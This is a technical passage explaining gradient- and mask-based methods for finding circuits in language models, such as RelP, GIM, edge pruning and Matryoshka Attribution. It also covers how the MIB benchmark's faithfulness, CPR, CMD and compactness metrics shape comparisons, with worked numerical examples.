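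The proof uses a baseline of zero. For a small change, the ordinary gradient is already accurate, and halving it makes it less so. If g falls from 3 to 2.9 and u from 2 to 1.95, h falls by 0.345. The ordinary gradient predicts 0.35 and the half rule predicts 0.175. Halving is also wrong when a patch changes only one factor. If g falls to 0 and u stays at 2, h falls by 6, but the half rule predicts 3. The half rule is therefore better suited to removing everything that feeds the MLP than to a close counterfactual, although Arora and colleagues use it for both.

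### Scoring connections with RelP

To score an edge between two neurons, Arora and colleagues multiply the source's activation by the modified gradient of the target with respect to the source, then scale the result by the target's score. If a source accounts for 2 of a target's activation of 5, and the target's score is 10, the edge's score is 2/5 × 10 = 4.

The gradient-based score for an edge between two neurons includes paths through other neurons in between. Blocking the gradient at the MLP layers between the source and target leaves only the direct connection. On subject–verb agreement, selecting edges with this block gave more faithful circuits than selecting them without it or by IG-inputs with ten steps.

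### GIM and self-repair

When a researcher overwrites one component, others sometimes compensate, which makes the component look unimportant. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that self-repair also happens inside a single attention head. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways.

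The first change is to the softmax. Suppose a head reads from three positions with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions carry the same information. If one of their scores falls to 0, the softmax moves the weight to the other and the output hardly changes. If both fall to 0, the output drops from 0.99 to 0.67.

The gradient misses this joint effect. For attention score aⱼ, with weights s and with gₖ as the gradient of the output with respect to weight sₖ, Edin and colleagues show that

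∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The first two positions have equal gradients, so their difference is zero. Only the third position contributes to the sum, and its weight is just 0.009. GIM recalculates the softmax at a temperature of 2, so it halves all the scores first. This raises the third weight to 0.063 and strengthens the gradient.

| | Drop when one score falls to 0 | Drop when both fall to 0 |
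|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.009 | 0.324 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | 0.119 | 0.237 |

The last row applies the formula with the flattened weights. An implementation that also divides by the temperature, as an exact derivative would, halves those two figures. Either way, the higher temperature makes the joint estimate more accurate and the single estimate less accurate. In this situation, GIM is therefore poor at predicting the effects of single patches but better at finding components that matter together.

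Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 cases of attention self-repair per input on average, depending on the model and dataset, though the count also depends on their thresholds. They acknowledge that they "naively assumed" a change would always affect all the interacting scores, but an earlier component may affect only one of them.

The second change holds the normalisation scale constant, as RelP does, to counter another form of self-repair. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4). Normalisation divides their sum by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the sum of these coordinates, 1.4. Removing the first component leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The output falls by only 0.4 because the second component's contribution grows from 0.8 to 1. The ordinary gradient gives an estimated fall of 0.096. Holding the scale constant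 gives 0.6, the first component's contribution before the second's grew.

The third change corrects double counting rather than self-repair. Suppose x = 3, the query is 4x = 12, and the key is 5x = 15. Their product is 180, but input times gradient gives 360 because it counts the full product once through the query and again through the key. GIM divides the gradient by 2 at the query–key product, at the product of attention weights and values, and in the gated MLP. Edin and colleagues call this an oversimplification because a component may contribute more to one factor than the other.

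To see how much each change matters, they removed one change at a time and scored the input words of five models on six datasets. They measured how far the output fell on average as they replaced words with a blank, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring words. The table gives averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Version | Highest scores first (higher is better) | Lowest scores first (lower is better) |
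|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the division | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature is the most original part of GIM, but it contributed the least here. Edin and colleagues also chose its value of 2 using one of these models on two of the datasets. They expect the results to carry over to circuits because the gradient calculation is the same. But replacing a word with a blank is a large change that affects everything downstream, and dividing by 2 suits such a change better than it would suit a close counterfactual.

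### The objection that these gradients describe a different model

RelP and GIM compute gradients on a substitute model that matches the original on one prompt but responds differently to changes. The difference is most serious when RelP holds attention weights constant. Suppose a head reads from two positions with values of 1 and 0. Its weights are 0.9 and 0.1 on the original prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the counterfactual. The head's output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 only because the weights changed. If an earlier component changed the weights by changing the query, RelP gives it no score for that effect, because the gradient never reaches the query.

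Edin and colleagues likewise object that ignoring the attention weights can discard crucial information. A researcher can check for this by comparing the attention patterns on the two prompts. If the patterns are nearly the same, holding them constant loses little information. If they differ, the researcher can use GIM to score the queries and keys, or use AtP*'s attention repair to calculate how the weights would change.

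Arora and colleagues' main defence is that they use the substitute only to choose the components, then test the resulting circuit on the original model. If the modified gradients were badly misleading, the circuit should fail that test. This is a good answer for someone who wants a working circuit, but the test evaluates the chosen components as a group, so it doesn't show that each score is accurate or that the circuit includes everything that directed the attention.

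RelP is also fast, since it needs only one backward pass, and it satisfies completeness. With a baseline of zero and no bias terms, its scores for a complete slice add up to the output. The substitute gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the scores add up to the original's output too.

Scores can add up to that total and still be wrong individually. In the product h = 3 × 2, holding g constant assigns all 6 to u, holding u constant assigns all 6 to g, and the half rule assigns 3 to each. All three satisfy completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose among them. A score can also have the wrong sign even when completeness holds. The earlier example, 3x − 2x², equals x × (3 − 2x). Holding the bracket at its value for x = 1 gives x a score of 1, although the function falls as x rises from there.

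With a counterfactual baseline, even the total can be wrong. If the input to SiLU is 2 on the original prompt and −2 on the counterfactual, the output changes by 2.00. Holding σ at its original value of 0.88 gives the input a score of 4 × 0.88 = 3.52, while the output's score is 2.00. So the scores in successive layers may not add up to the same total, or to the difference between the model's two outputs.

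Completeness is still useful for finding programming errors. With a zero baseline and no bias terms, the scores of the whole residual stream, summed over all token positions, should equal the output at every layer. If the total matches the output just before the final normalisation but diverges from it in earlier layers, the code may be missing the half rule.

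## Learning the scores by training a mask

The methods so far calculate scores from a formula, and researchers then test the circuit formed by the top-scoring components. Mask learning uses that test as the training objective. Each component gets an adjustable number called a mask, and gradient descent adjusts the masks to replace as many components as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. The model's weights stay fixed.

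A mask α lies between 0 and 1. If a is the component's activation and a′ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, the component passes on

α × a + (1 − α) × a′

A mask of 1 keeps the component, a mask of 0 replaces it, and a value in between mixes the original with the replacement. All the masks act in the same forward pass, so training can pick up interactions that patching one component at a time would miss.

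Intermediate mask values cause a problem because a circuit must either include a component or leave it out. Suppose the output is min(h₁ + h₂, 1), both units are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and training penalises the sum of the masks. Keeping only h₁ gives an output of 1 with masks that sum to 1. Setting both masks to 0.5 gives the same output and the same sum, so the two solutions have the same loss. If training ends with both masks at 0.5, rounding keeps both units or removes both. Many methods therefore draw masks at random during training, often with values of exactly 0 or 1. If each unit is independently kept with 50% probability, both are missing a quarter of the time and the average output is 0.75, whereas always keeping just one unit gives an output of 1 for the same average penalty.

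### Uniform gradient sampling and edge pruning

Li and Janson (2024) proposed uniform gradient sampling in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The method estimates the probability θ that each edge belongs in the circuit. For every training prompt, it draws a mask for each edge. With probability θ(1 − θ) the mask is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 0 or 1. At θ = 0.9, for example, the edge's value is kept 85.5% of the time, replaced 5.5%, and blended with its replacement the other 9%.

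Only the mixed draws provide a gradient for that edge. Averaging this gradient over all mask values from 0 to 1 gives the effect of patching the edge while the other edges are in random states. IG-activations gives the effect of a patch in the same way when it moves one unit at a time. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit that matched the model's predictions about as well.

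Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also train a mask for each edge. In a normal transformer, all components read the same residual stream, but with edge masks each one reads its own mixture of earlier outputs. The software has to store those outputs separately, which takes more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges.

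When only edges had masks, edge pruning tended to remove too few of them, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once. Training has a target for the share of edges to remove, and they recommend setting it above 100% because runs usually end slightly below the target.

They compared running times on the indirect-object task, using one GPU and removing 96.6% of the edges. Divergence is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, so lower is better.

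| Method | Time, 200 examples | Divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | – | – |

Edge pruning takes hardly any longer with more examples because the number of training steps is fixed. On a small dataset, it takes over 100 times as long as attribution patching but finds a much better circuit.

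A bigger drawback is that each training run targets one circuit size and does not rank the components, so a researcher who wants circuits of ten sizes has to train ten times. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes existing mask methods as compute-intensive, unstable and hard to tune. Bhaskar and colleagues, however, report that edge pruning gives consistent results from different random starting points.

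### The Matryoshka algorithm

Matryoshka Attribution learns one score per component and uses those scores to build masks for every circuit size. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components.
2. Draw an original prompt and its counterfactual.
3. Give each component the mask σ(s + c), where s is its score and σ is the sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve as in SiLU. Choose the constant c so that all the masks add up to k.
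4. Run the model with each component mixed according to its mask.
5. Measure the logit difference between the original prompt's correct answer and the counterfactual's, and use its gradient to update the scores.

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are:

| Budget | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| k = 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

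The budget fixes the sum of the masks, so training needs no penalty for size. A larger budget raises every mask but never changes their order. As training pushes the scores further apart, the masks move closer to 0 and 1. To extract a circuit, a researcher keeps the k components with the highest scores and replaces the rest completely. Each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls.

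Since the budget changes at every step, the scores have to work reasonably well for circuits of all sizes. This requires a compromise when the best smaller circuit isn't contained in the best larger one. Suppose the output is the larger of 0.6h₃ and h₁h₂, with all three units at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The best one-unit circuit is h₃, but the best two-unit circuit is h₁ and h₂, so no single ranking gives both.

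The compromise seems small in practice. Arora and colleagues used two other methods to train a separate mask for each of several circuit sizes, then checked how much of each smaller circuit reappeared in the larger ones. On average, 97% reappeared with one method and 90% with the other, although some overlap is automatic when the larger circuit contains much of the model. These separate runs took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka.

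### The first step is a form of integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step, averaged over budgets, gives a version of integrated gradients. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with all scores starting at zero:

1. With equal scores, every component gets the same mask, t = k/N.
2. In this partly patched run, multiply the gradient at component j by the difference between the component's current and counterfactual values. The result, eⱼ(t), is how fast the logit difference rises as that component's mask increases.
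3. Raising the component's score increases its mask at the rate t(1 − t), the slope of the sigmoid. The masks must still add up to k, so all of them then shrink slightly. The net effect on the logit difference is t(1 − t) times the gap between eⱼ(t) and the average over all components.
4. Averaging over budgets means integrating over t from 0 to 1.

With η as the learning rate, the expected score after one step is

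sⱼ = (η/6) × (Aⱼ − the average of A over all components), where Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) × eⱼ(t) dt

apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

The scores are "centred" because their average has been subtracted from each one. If three components have A values of 4, 1 and 1, their centred values are 2, −1 and −1. The ranking stays the same. A negative score only means that a component contributes less than average, so the component may still help the model give the right answer.

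The weight 6t(1 − t) is 0 at both ends of the path and 1.5 in the middle, and the middle half receives 69% of the total weight. The scores therefore depend mostly on runs where the components are about half patched. Attribution patching takes its gradient at the original end, where this weight is zero. If small budgets are drawn more often, the weight becomes 2(1 − t), which emphasises the counterfactual end and therefore small circuits.

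Arora and colleagues specify that this is integrated gradients in the IG-inputs sense, not conductance. But Matryoshka's path blends the activations of all components at once instead of the prompts' embeddings, much like the AutoCircuit variant described earlier. In the two-unit network h₁ = x, h₂ = x², F = h₁h₂, IG-inputs gave 8/3 and 4. If only the two hidden units have masks, A is 4 for each, as in IG-activations with the whole layer moved together. Centring then makes both scores 0.

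The proof also doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser used for most of the paper's results. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, ε. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, gradients of 0.001 and 0.0001 produce first steps of almost the same size, so only their signs matter. With ε = 0.01, the larger gradient produces a first step about nine times as large, and the scores are again close to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues needed the larger ε to get good results on neurons.

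### What further training adds

After the first step, the masks differ, so training measures each component while the components with higher scores are mostly kept. This helps when components duplicate each other. Suppose the output is min(h₁ + h₂, 1) + 0.4h₃, with all three units at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

| Ranking | Output with the top unit | Output with the top two |
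|---|---|---|
| Patching one unit at a time: h₃, then h₁ and h₂ tied | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Matryoshka's first step: h₁ and h₂ tied, then h₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Best ranking: h₁, h₃, h₂ | 1 | 1.4 |

Patching ranks h₃ first because h₁ and h₂ are duplicates, so either can replace the other. The first step of Matryoshka gives h₁ and h₂ an A of 0.5 each and h₃ an A of 0.4, so the duplicates take the first two places. The best ranking also has the lowest training loss, and further training can reach it once small differences between h₁ and h₂ break the tie.

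Arora and colleagues measured the benefit of learning in real models by comparing the full method with a version that has learning switched off, which should stay close to the theorem's scores. They used two metrics. CPR, from MIB, is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit preserves, averaged over circuit sizes. Compactness is based on how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. The first four rows below average MIB's 12 combinations of task and model. The last three average eight tasks in Llama-3.1 8B.

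| Components | Version | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | IG-inputs, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| | Matryoshka without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| | Matryoshka, 500 training steps | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| | Matryoshka, 5,000 training steps | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| MLP neurons | Matryoshka without learning | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| | Matryoshka, 5,000 training steps | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| | The same, with small budgets drawn more often | 3.9 | 0.62 |

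Without learning, Matryoshka performs about as well as IG-inputs, as we would expect from the theorem. Training raises CPR a lot but barely changes compactness, and the default version's compactness falls on neurons. Training therefore mostly increases the logit difference and does little to help find small circuits that still get the answer right.

Results for individual tasks can also depend on the random seed. The average CPR for heads and MLP layers varied by only about 0.04 over three seeds. But for Llama on the harder science questions, the headline run scored 2.99, while the three-seed mean was 2.50.

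### The impossibility theorem

Arora and colleagues argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply to Matryoshka, because the theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, and Matryoshka is neither. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores carries no information. Under plain gradient descent the sum stays at zero, so completeness fails. Linearity fails because the method only compares components with each other. A component on its own always receives the whole budget, so its score stays at zero. If the method were linear, each component in a sum of separate functions, one per component, would get the same score as it gets on its own, so every score would be zero.

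This argument is correct, but it shows only that the theorem does not rule out the method. The theorem does not rule out random scores either, since they are also neither complete nor linear. The earlier pair of models, x and 3x − 2x², shows that the same ambiguity can remain. Suppose a second component contributes 0.5 to each model, so that there is something to rank. The first component then has A = 1 in both models, even though a small increase in x raises one output and lowers the other. Replacing x completely lowers both outputs by 1, which gives training no basis for distinguishing the models either.

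Their second argument is stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended optimising directly for the task, and Matryoshka does this by letting the user choose the loss. But the default loss is designed for choosing which components to keep, so someone who wants to predict the effect of a small change would need a different one.

### The risk of training on the test

MIB calculates CPR from the logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its counterfactual value. Matryoshka trains on almost the same quantity, so a high CPR partly shows that the optimisation worked. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects missing from the public data. This guards against memorising examples, but a method could still exploit a weakness in the metric.

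One such weakness is that the logit difference has no upper limit. Suppose some components raise it by 5, others lower it by 3, and it is 0 when every component is replaced. The full model scores 2, but a circuit without the opposing components scores 5, or 2.5 times as much. A CPR of 6.2 therefore means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that promote an answer, which is what Mueller and colleagues intended CPR to measure, but they do not reproduce the model's behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

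Arora and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of objective matters. On ten tasks with heads and MLP layers, training on the logit difference gave an average CPR of 1.67. A loss based on KL divergence, presumably from the full model's predictions, gave 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases. They also tried replacing the top-scoring components and training the model to give the counterfactual answer. This lowered CPR and compactness but improved the versions of those metrics that replace the top components. They call both results unsurprising.

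A better check uses evidence that played no part in training. Earlier research used causal interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 of Llama that are important for four arithmetic tasks. When trained with plain gradient descent or a large ε, Matryoshka found these neurons at least as well as integrated gradients did, so its training objective can lead to the right neurons. With the usual small ε, it did no better than chance. The two other mask methods also did no better than chance, even though their average CPRs on the same tasks were 2.8 and 3.5, compared with 1.1 for integrated gradients.

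## Setting up a fair comparison

Which attribution method wins a test can depend on how the test is designed. In the two tests from Dhamdhere and colleagues described earlier, gradient times activation won when they removed single filters, and conductance won when they used the top filters to tell classes apart. Gradient times activation also won the removal test on a classifier of positive and negative reviews, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.88. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledged that removing one filter at a time favours gradient times activation.

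They removed each filter by setting its output to zero, which may favor gradient times activation, because that method is a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing the filter. Conductance instead measures the change from a baseline image, on which the filter may be active. They also tested each method on its own ten highest-scoring filters, so the test did not penalize a method for missing an important filter.

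The feature-selection test used four sets of five image labels, with about 30 training images and 20 test images per label. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of classifiers trained only on each method's highest-scoring filters.

| Method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 47 | 49 | 56 | 60 |
| Internal influence | 49 | 62 | 71 | 73 |
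| Gradient times activation | 57 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| Conductance | 69 | 82 | 86 | 88 |

On average, conductance came first for every number of filters, although internal influence narrowly beat it on one set (kinds of boat) with 15 filters. With roughly 400 test images in total, the lead at 20 filters could be chance, but the 12-point lead at five filters is too large to be chance.

The removal test measures how much one filter matters to one prediction, while the selection test measures how well a group of filters distinguishes classes. Comparing methods on a language model involves more choices of this kind, and MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, fixes most of them in advance.

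### Task and model

MIB's circuit track covers four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It tests each task on only some of them.

| Task | What the model has to do | Training, validation and public test examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives an object | 10,000 / 10,000 / 1,000 | All four |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 51,800 / 7,404 / 2,000 | Llama |
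| Multiple choice | Pick the letter of a colour stated in the question | 110 / 50 / 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| Science questions, easy | Pick the letter of the right answer | 2,251 / 570 / 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
| Science questions, hard | The same | 1,119 / 299 / 586 | Llama |

Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the multiple-choice tasks because they were less studied. A well-studied task makes it easy to compare results with earlier work, but it favours methods developed on it.

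A circuit for a task means little if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the indirect-object prompts right but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions, so MIB uses it only for the indirect-object task. MIB leaves Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because they split numbers into single digits, so many answers take more than one token.

Accuracy also depends on how one measures it. Llama completes only 71% of the indirect-object prompts correctly when it can write any token, but it always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. A test based on the difference between these two logits measures only the choice between the names, so it cannot find the components that make the model write a name at all.

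### Counterfactual pairs

MIB has eight kinds of counterfactual for the indirect-object task. Three of them, applied to the prompt "Nick and John went out, and Nick gave a nail to", would look like this:

| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Nick and John went out, and Bob gave a nail to" | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| "Nick and John went out, and John gave a nail to" | Nick | Which name is repeated |
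| "Max and Fred went out, and Max gave a nail to" | Fred | The names, but not their arrangement |

The circuit track uses the version with Bob, which favours methods that find the components responding to the repeated name. A component that only records the names in the first half of the sentence has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. With Max and Fred, patching that component does have an effect, but patching one that tracks only the position of the repeated name does not.

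A logit difference doesn't work for some pairs. In the multiple-choice task, changing "salmon" to "banana" throughout the question leaves the right letter unchanged, so the difference between the logits of the two right answers is always zero. Moving the right answer from D to C avoids the problem.

The model should also do well on the counterfactual prompts. Qwen answers every original multiple-choice question correctly, but its accuracy falls to 52% when random letters replace A, B, C and D. So for about half of those prompt pairs, the counterfactual activations come from a run in which the model answered incorrectly.

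Paired data limits a comparison to tasks that someone can write as templates. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated their neuron-circuit experiments on unpaired data, with zero as the baseline for the scores. They still needed the alternative verb to measure the logit difference, so using unpaired data removes only part of the limitation.

### Component type

The choice of component can matter far more than the choice of method. On subject–verb agreement in Llama, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those layers' outputs. A method tested on neurons would therefore look much better than one tested on MLP outputs, even if both used the same formula.

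Sparse autoencoders further complicate the comparison because their features reproduce a layer's activations imperfectly. Arora and colleagues treat the leftover error as a component with its own score, and include it in the circuit only if that score is high enough. If they always included the error, it would carry some of the layer's signal without counting toward the circuit's size.

MIB compares circuits of nodes with circuits of edges by converting both into a number of edges. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges. Including part of a node's output counts as the same fraction of those edges:

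|C| = Σ over edges (u, v) in C of (values of u in the circuit) / (all values of u)

In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer feeds all 12 MLP layers, the final output, and the query, key and value of each of the 132 heads in later layers. That makes 12 + 1 + 396 = 409 outgoing edges. A head in the last layer has only two, to the last MLP layer and the output.

The model has 32,491 edges, so MIB's smallest circuit, at 0.1%, can hold 32. A whole first-layer head counts as 409 edges and would first fit in the 2% circuit. To avoid a series of empty circuits, Mueller and colleagues apply node methods to the individual values in a component's output. A first-layer head outputs 768 values, so each counts as 409/768 of an edge, or about 0.53.

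The rule makes the sizes comparable, but it favours edge methods. If only one of the head's 409 connections matters, an edge method can include just that connection, which counts as 1, while a node method has to include the whole head, which counts as 409. The rule also makes an early node add more to the count than a late one. Someone who wants to know which formula is better should compare node scores with node scores and edge scores with edge scores.

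### Ablation

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt and overwrite everything outside the circuit. There are four common replacement values:

- Counterfactual ablation uses the component's value on the paired prompt, so it removes only what distinguishes the two prompts.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, so it removes everything that varies across that dataset.
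- Zero ablation removes the component's whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every prompt.
- Optimal ablation, from Li and Janson, uses a constant learned by gradient descent to do as little damage to the model's predictions as possible.

The edge in the earlier example carried 5.0 on "The teacher" and 5.1 on "The teachers". Replacing 5.0 with the counterfactual value of 5.1 gave an estimated change in output of 0.2, while replacing it with zero gave 10. Replacing it with the mean of a dataset that is half singular and half plural would give 0.1. Including this edge would therefore help a method in a test with zero ablation, but waste a place in the circuit in a test with counterfactual ablation.

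Methods tend to do best when the test uses the same replacement values they used to compute their scores. Mueller and colleagues evaluate every circuit with counterfactual ablation and, as they expected, found an advantage for scores that also used counterfactual values. A fair comparison should give all methods the same baseline or report results under more than one kind of ablation.

### Output score and faithfulness

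A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Let m be the output score, which in MIB is the logit difference between the original prompt's right answer and the counterfactual's. With N for the full model and ∅ for the model with every component ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and −3 when every component takes its counterfactual value. A circuit with m = 1.5 then has a faithfulness of 4.5/6 = 0.75. Under mean ablation, the fully ablated model might have no preference, so m(∅) = 0, and the same circuit score of 1.5 would give a faithfulness of 0.5. Faithfulness values from papers that use different ablations are therefore not comparable.

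When the full model has only a weak preference, the denominator is small, so faithfulness is sensitive to errors in m(C). If the gap between the full and ablated models is 0.2, an error of 0.1 in m(C) changes faithfulness by 0.5.

Researchers must also choose how to average over prompts. The Matryoshka paper by Arora and colleagues computes a ratio for each prompt and averages the ratios, while the neuron-circuit paper by Arora and colleagues averages the logit differences and then divides. Suppose m is 4 on one prompt and 0.2 on another for the full model, 2 and 0.6 for the circuit, and 0 on both for the ablated model. The average of the ratios is (0.5 + 3)/2 = 1.75, while the ratio of the averages is 1.3/2.1 = 0.62. Averaging the ratios gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model is nearly undecided.

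### Circuit completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of the mechanism. Take a network with output min(h₁ + h₂, 1), where both units are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The circuit with only h₁ has a faithfulness of 1, but it leaves out h₂, which could produce the same output on its own.

Circuit completeness tests for this by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. It is unrelated to the completeness axiom. With C̄ for everything outside the circuit, the formula is

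completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The best value is 0, because removing a circuit that contains the whole mechanism should eliminate the behaviour. Removing the circuit with only h₁ leaves h₂, which still gives an output of 1, so the value is 1, the same as if nothing had been removed.

A circuit can have a low completeness value and still lack components that produce the behaviour. If the output is h₁h₂, removing h₁ alone brings the output to 0. The circuit with only h₁ then gets a perfect completeness of 0, even though it lacks h₂ and its faithfulness is also 0. Mueller and colleagues leave the measure out of MIB because it is easy to damage a behaviour without having found everything that produces it. Arora and colleagues report it alongside faithfulness, which would reveal the problem in this example.

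### From scores to circuits

An attribution method returns a list of scores, and researchers must choose how to turn that list into circuits. Ranking by value puts the most helpful components first, while ranking by absolute value also includes components that strongly push the output away from the right answer. Suppose three edges add 5, −4 and 1 to the logit difference, for a total of 2. Keeping the two edges with the highest values gives a circuit with m = 6 and a faithfulness of 3, while keeping the two with the largest magnitudes gives m = 1 and a faithfulness of 0.5.

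Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for both of these goals, and they define a separate metric for each. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the full model, whether or not that helps on the task. MIB ranks by value for CPR and by absolute value for CMD.

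Taking the top-scoring edges can also select edges that no chain of other selected edges connects to the output. These edges contribute nothing but still add to the circuit's size. An alternative is to build the circuit backward from the output, always adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. MIB mostly takes the top-scoring edges and uses the backward search only for a method whose scores are not comparable between different parts of the model.

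### Averaging over circuit sizes

A single circuit size would favour whichever method happens to do well at that size. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so lower is better:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

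Here k is the proportion of edges in the circuit. MIB approximates each area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

We can now compare two imaginary methods. Method A has a faithfulness of 0 with up to 0.5% of the edges, 0.9 with 1% to 50%, and 1 with 100%. Method B has a faithfulness of 0 with up to 5% of the edges and 1 with 10% or more.

| Circuit sizes | Share of the range | Area added to A's CMD | Area added to B's CMD |
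|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| 10% to 20% | 10% | 0.010 | 0 |
| 20% to 100% | 80% | 0.055 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 0.081 | 0.074 |

B ranks above A because A falls short by 0.1 over a wide range of large circuits. But A finds a circuit with 90% of the behaviour using a tenth of the edges that B needs, so most researchers who want a small circuit to study would choose A.

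The problem is that MIB spaces its circuit sizes roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale but measures area on a linear one. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the edges, yet they cover only a tenth of the range. About 80% of the range lies between 20% and 100%, where the curve has just three points. Faithfulness at 100% is always 1, so only two of those points depend on the method.

This also explains the scores of a random ranking. Removing a random half of the edges usually destroys the behaviour, so faithfulness stays near 0 when up to 50% of the edges are kept. The trapezoid rule then draws a straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%, and the area under it is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A random ranking therefore gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, random scores gave a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. A CPR of 0.3 is therefore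 about as good as random, even though the scale appears to start at 0.

When faithfulness never exceeds 1, the CPR and CMD of a set of circuits add up to 0.999, the width of the range, so the two metrics contain the same information. This changes when circuits leave out components that oppose the right answer, which can push faithfulness above 1. Suppose Method C has a faithfulness of 0 up to 10%, 3 at 20% and 50%, and 1 at 100%. Its CPR is 2.05, more than twice the score for perfect faithfulness at every size. Its CMD is 1.35, much worse than random.

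Faithfulness far above 1 at some circuit sizes can also cancel out faithfulness below 1 at others in the average, as Arora and colleagues point out in the Matryoshka paper. A CPR of 1 is therefore not evidence that a method's circuits match the model.

### Compactness and fixed targets

In response, Arora and colleagues introduced compactness, a metric that changes both the scale and the output score. At each circuit size, it measures the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual answer. It then averages these shares over the logarithm of circuit size, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

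Suppose the share is 0 wherever Methods A and B have a faithfulness of 0, and 1 wherever their faithfulness is at least 0.9. A's compactness is then 0.72 and B's is 0.38, the opposite of their order under CMD. The share can't exceed 1, so Method C gains nothing from its inflated logit difference.

Compactness doesn't measure how strongly the circuit prefers an answer. In the example where m runs from −3 to 3, any faithfulness above 0.5 makes m positive, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 on every prompt would do as well as one that matches the model exactly. Compactness therefore favours methods that find small circuits that give the right answer, whether or not those circuits reproduce the model's confidence.

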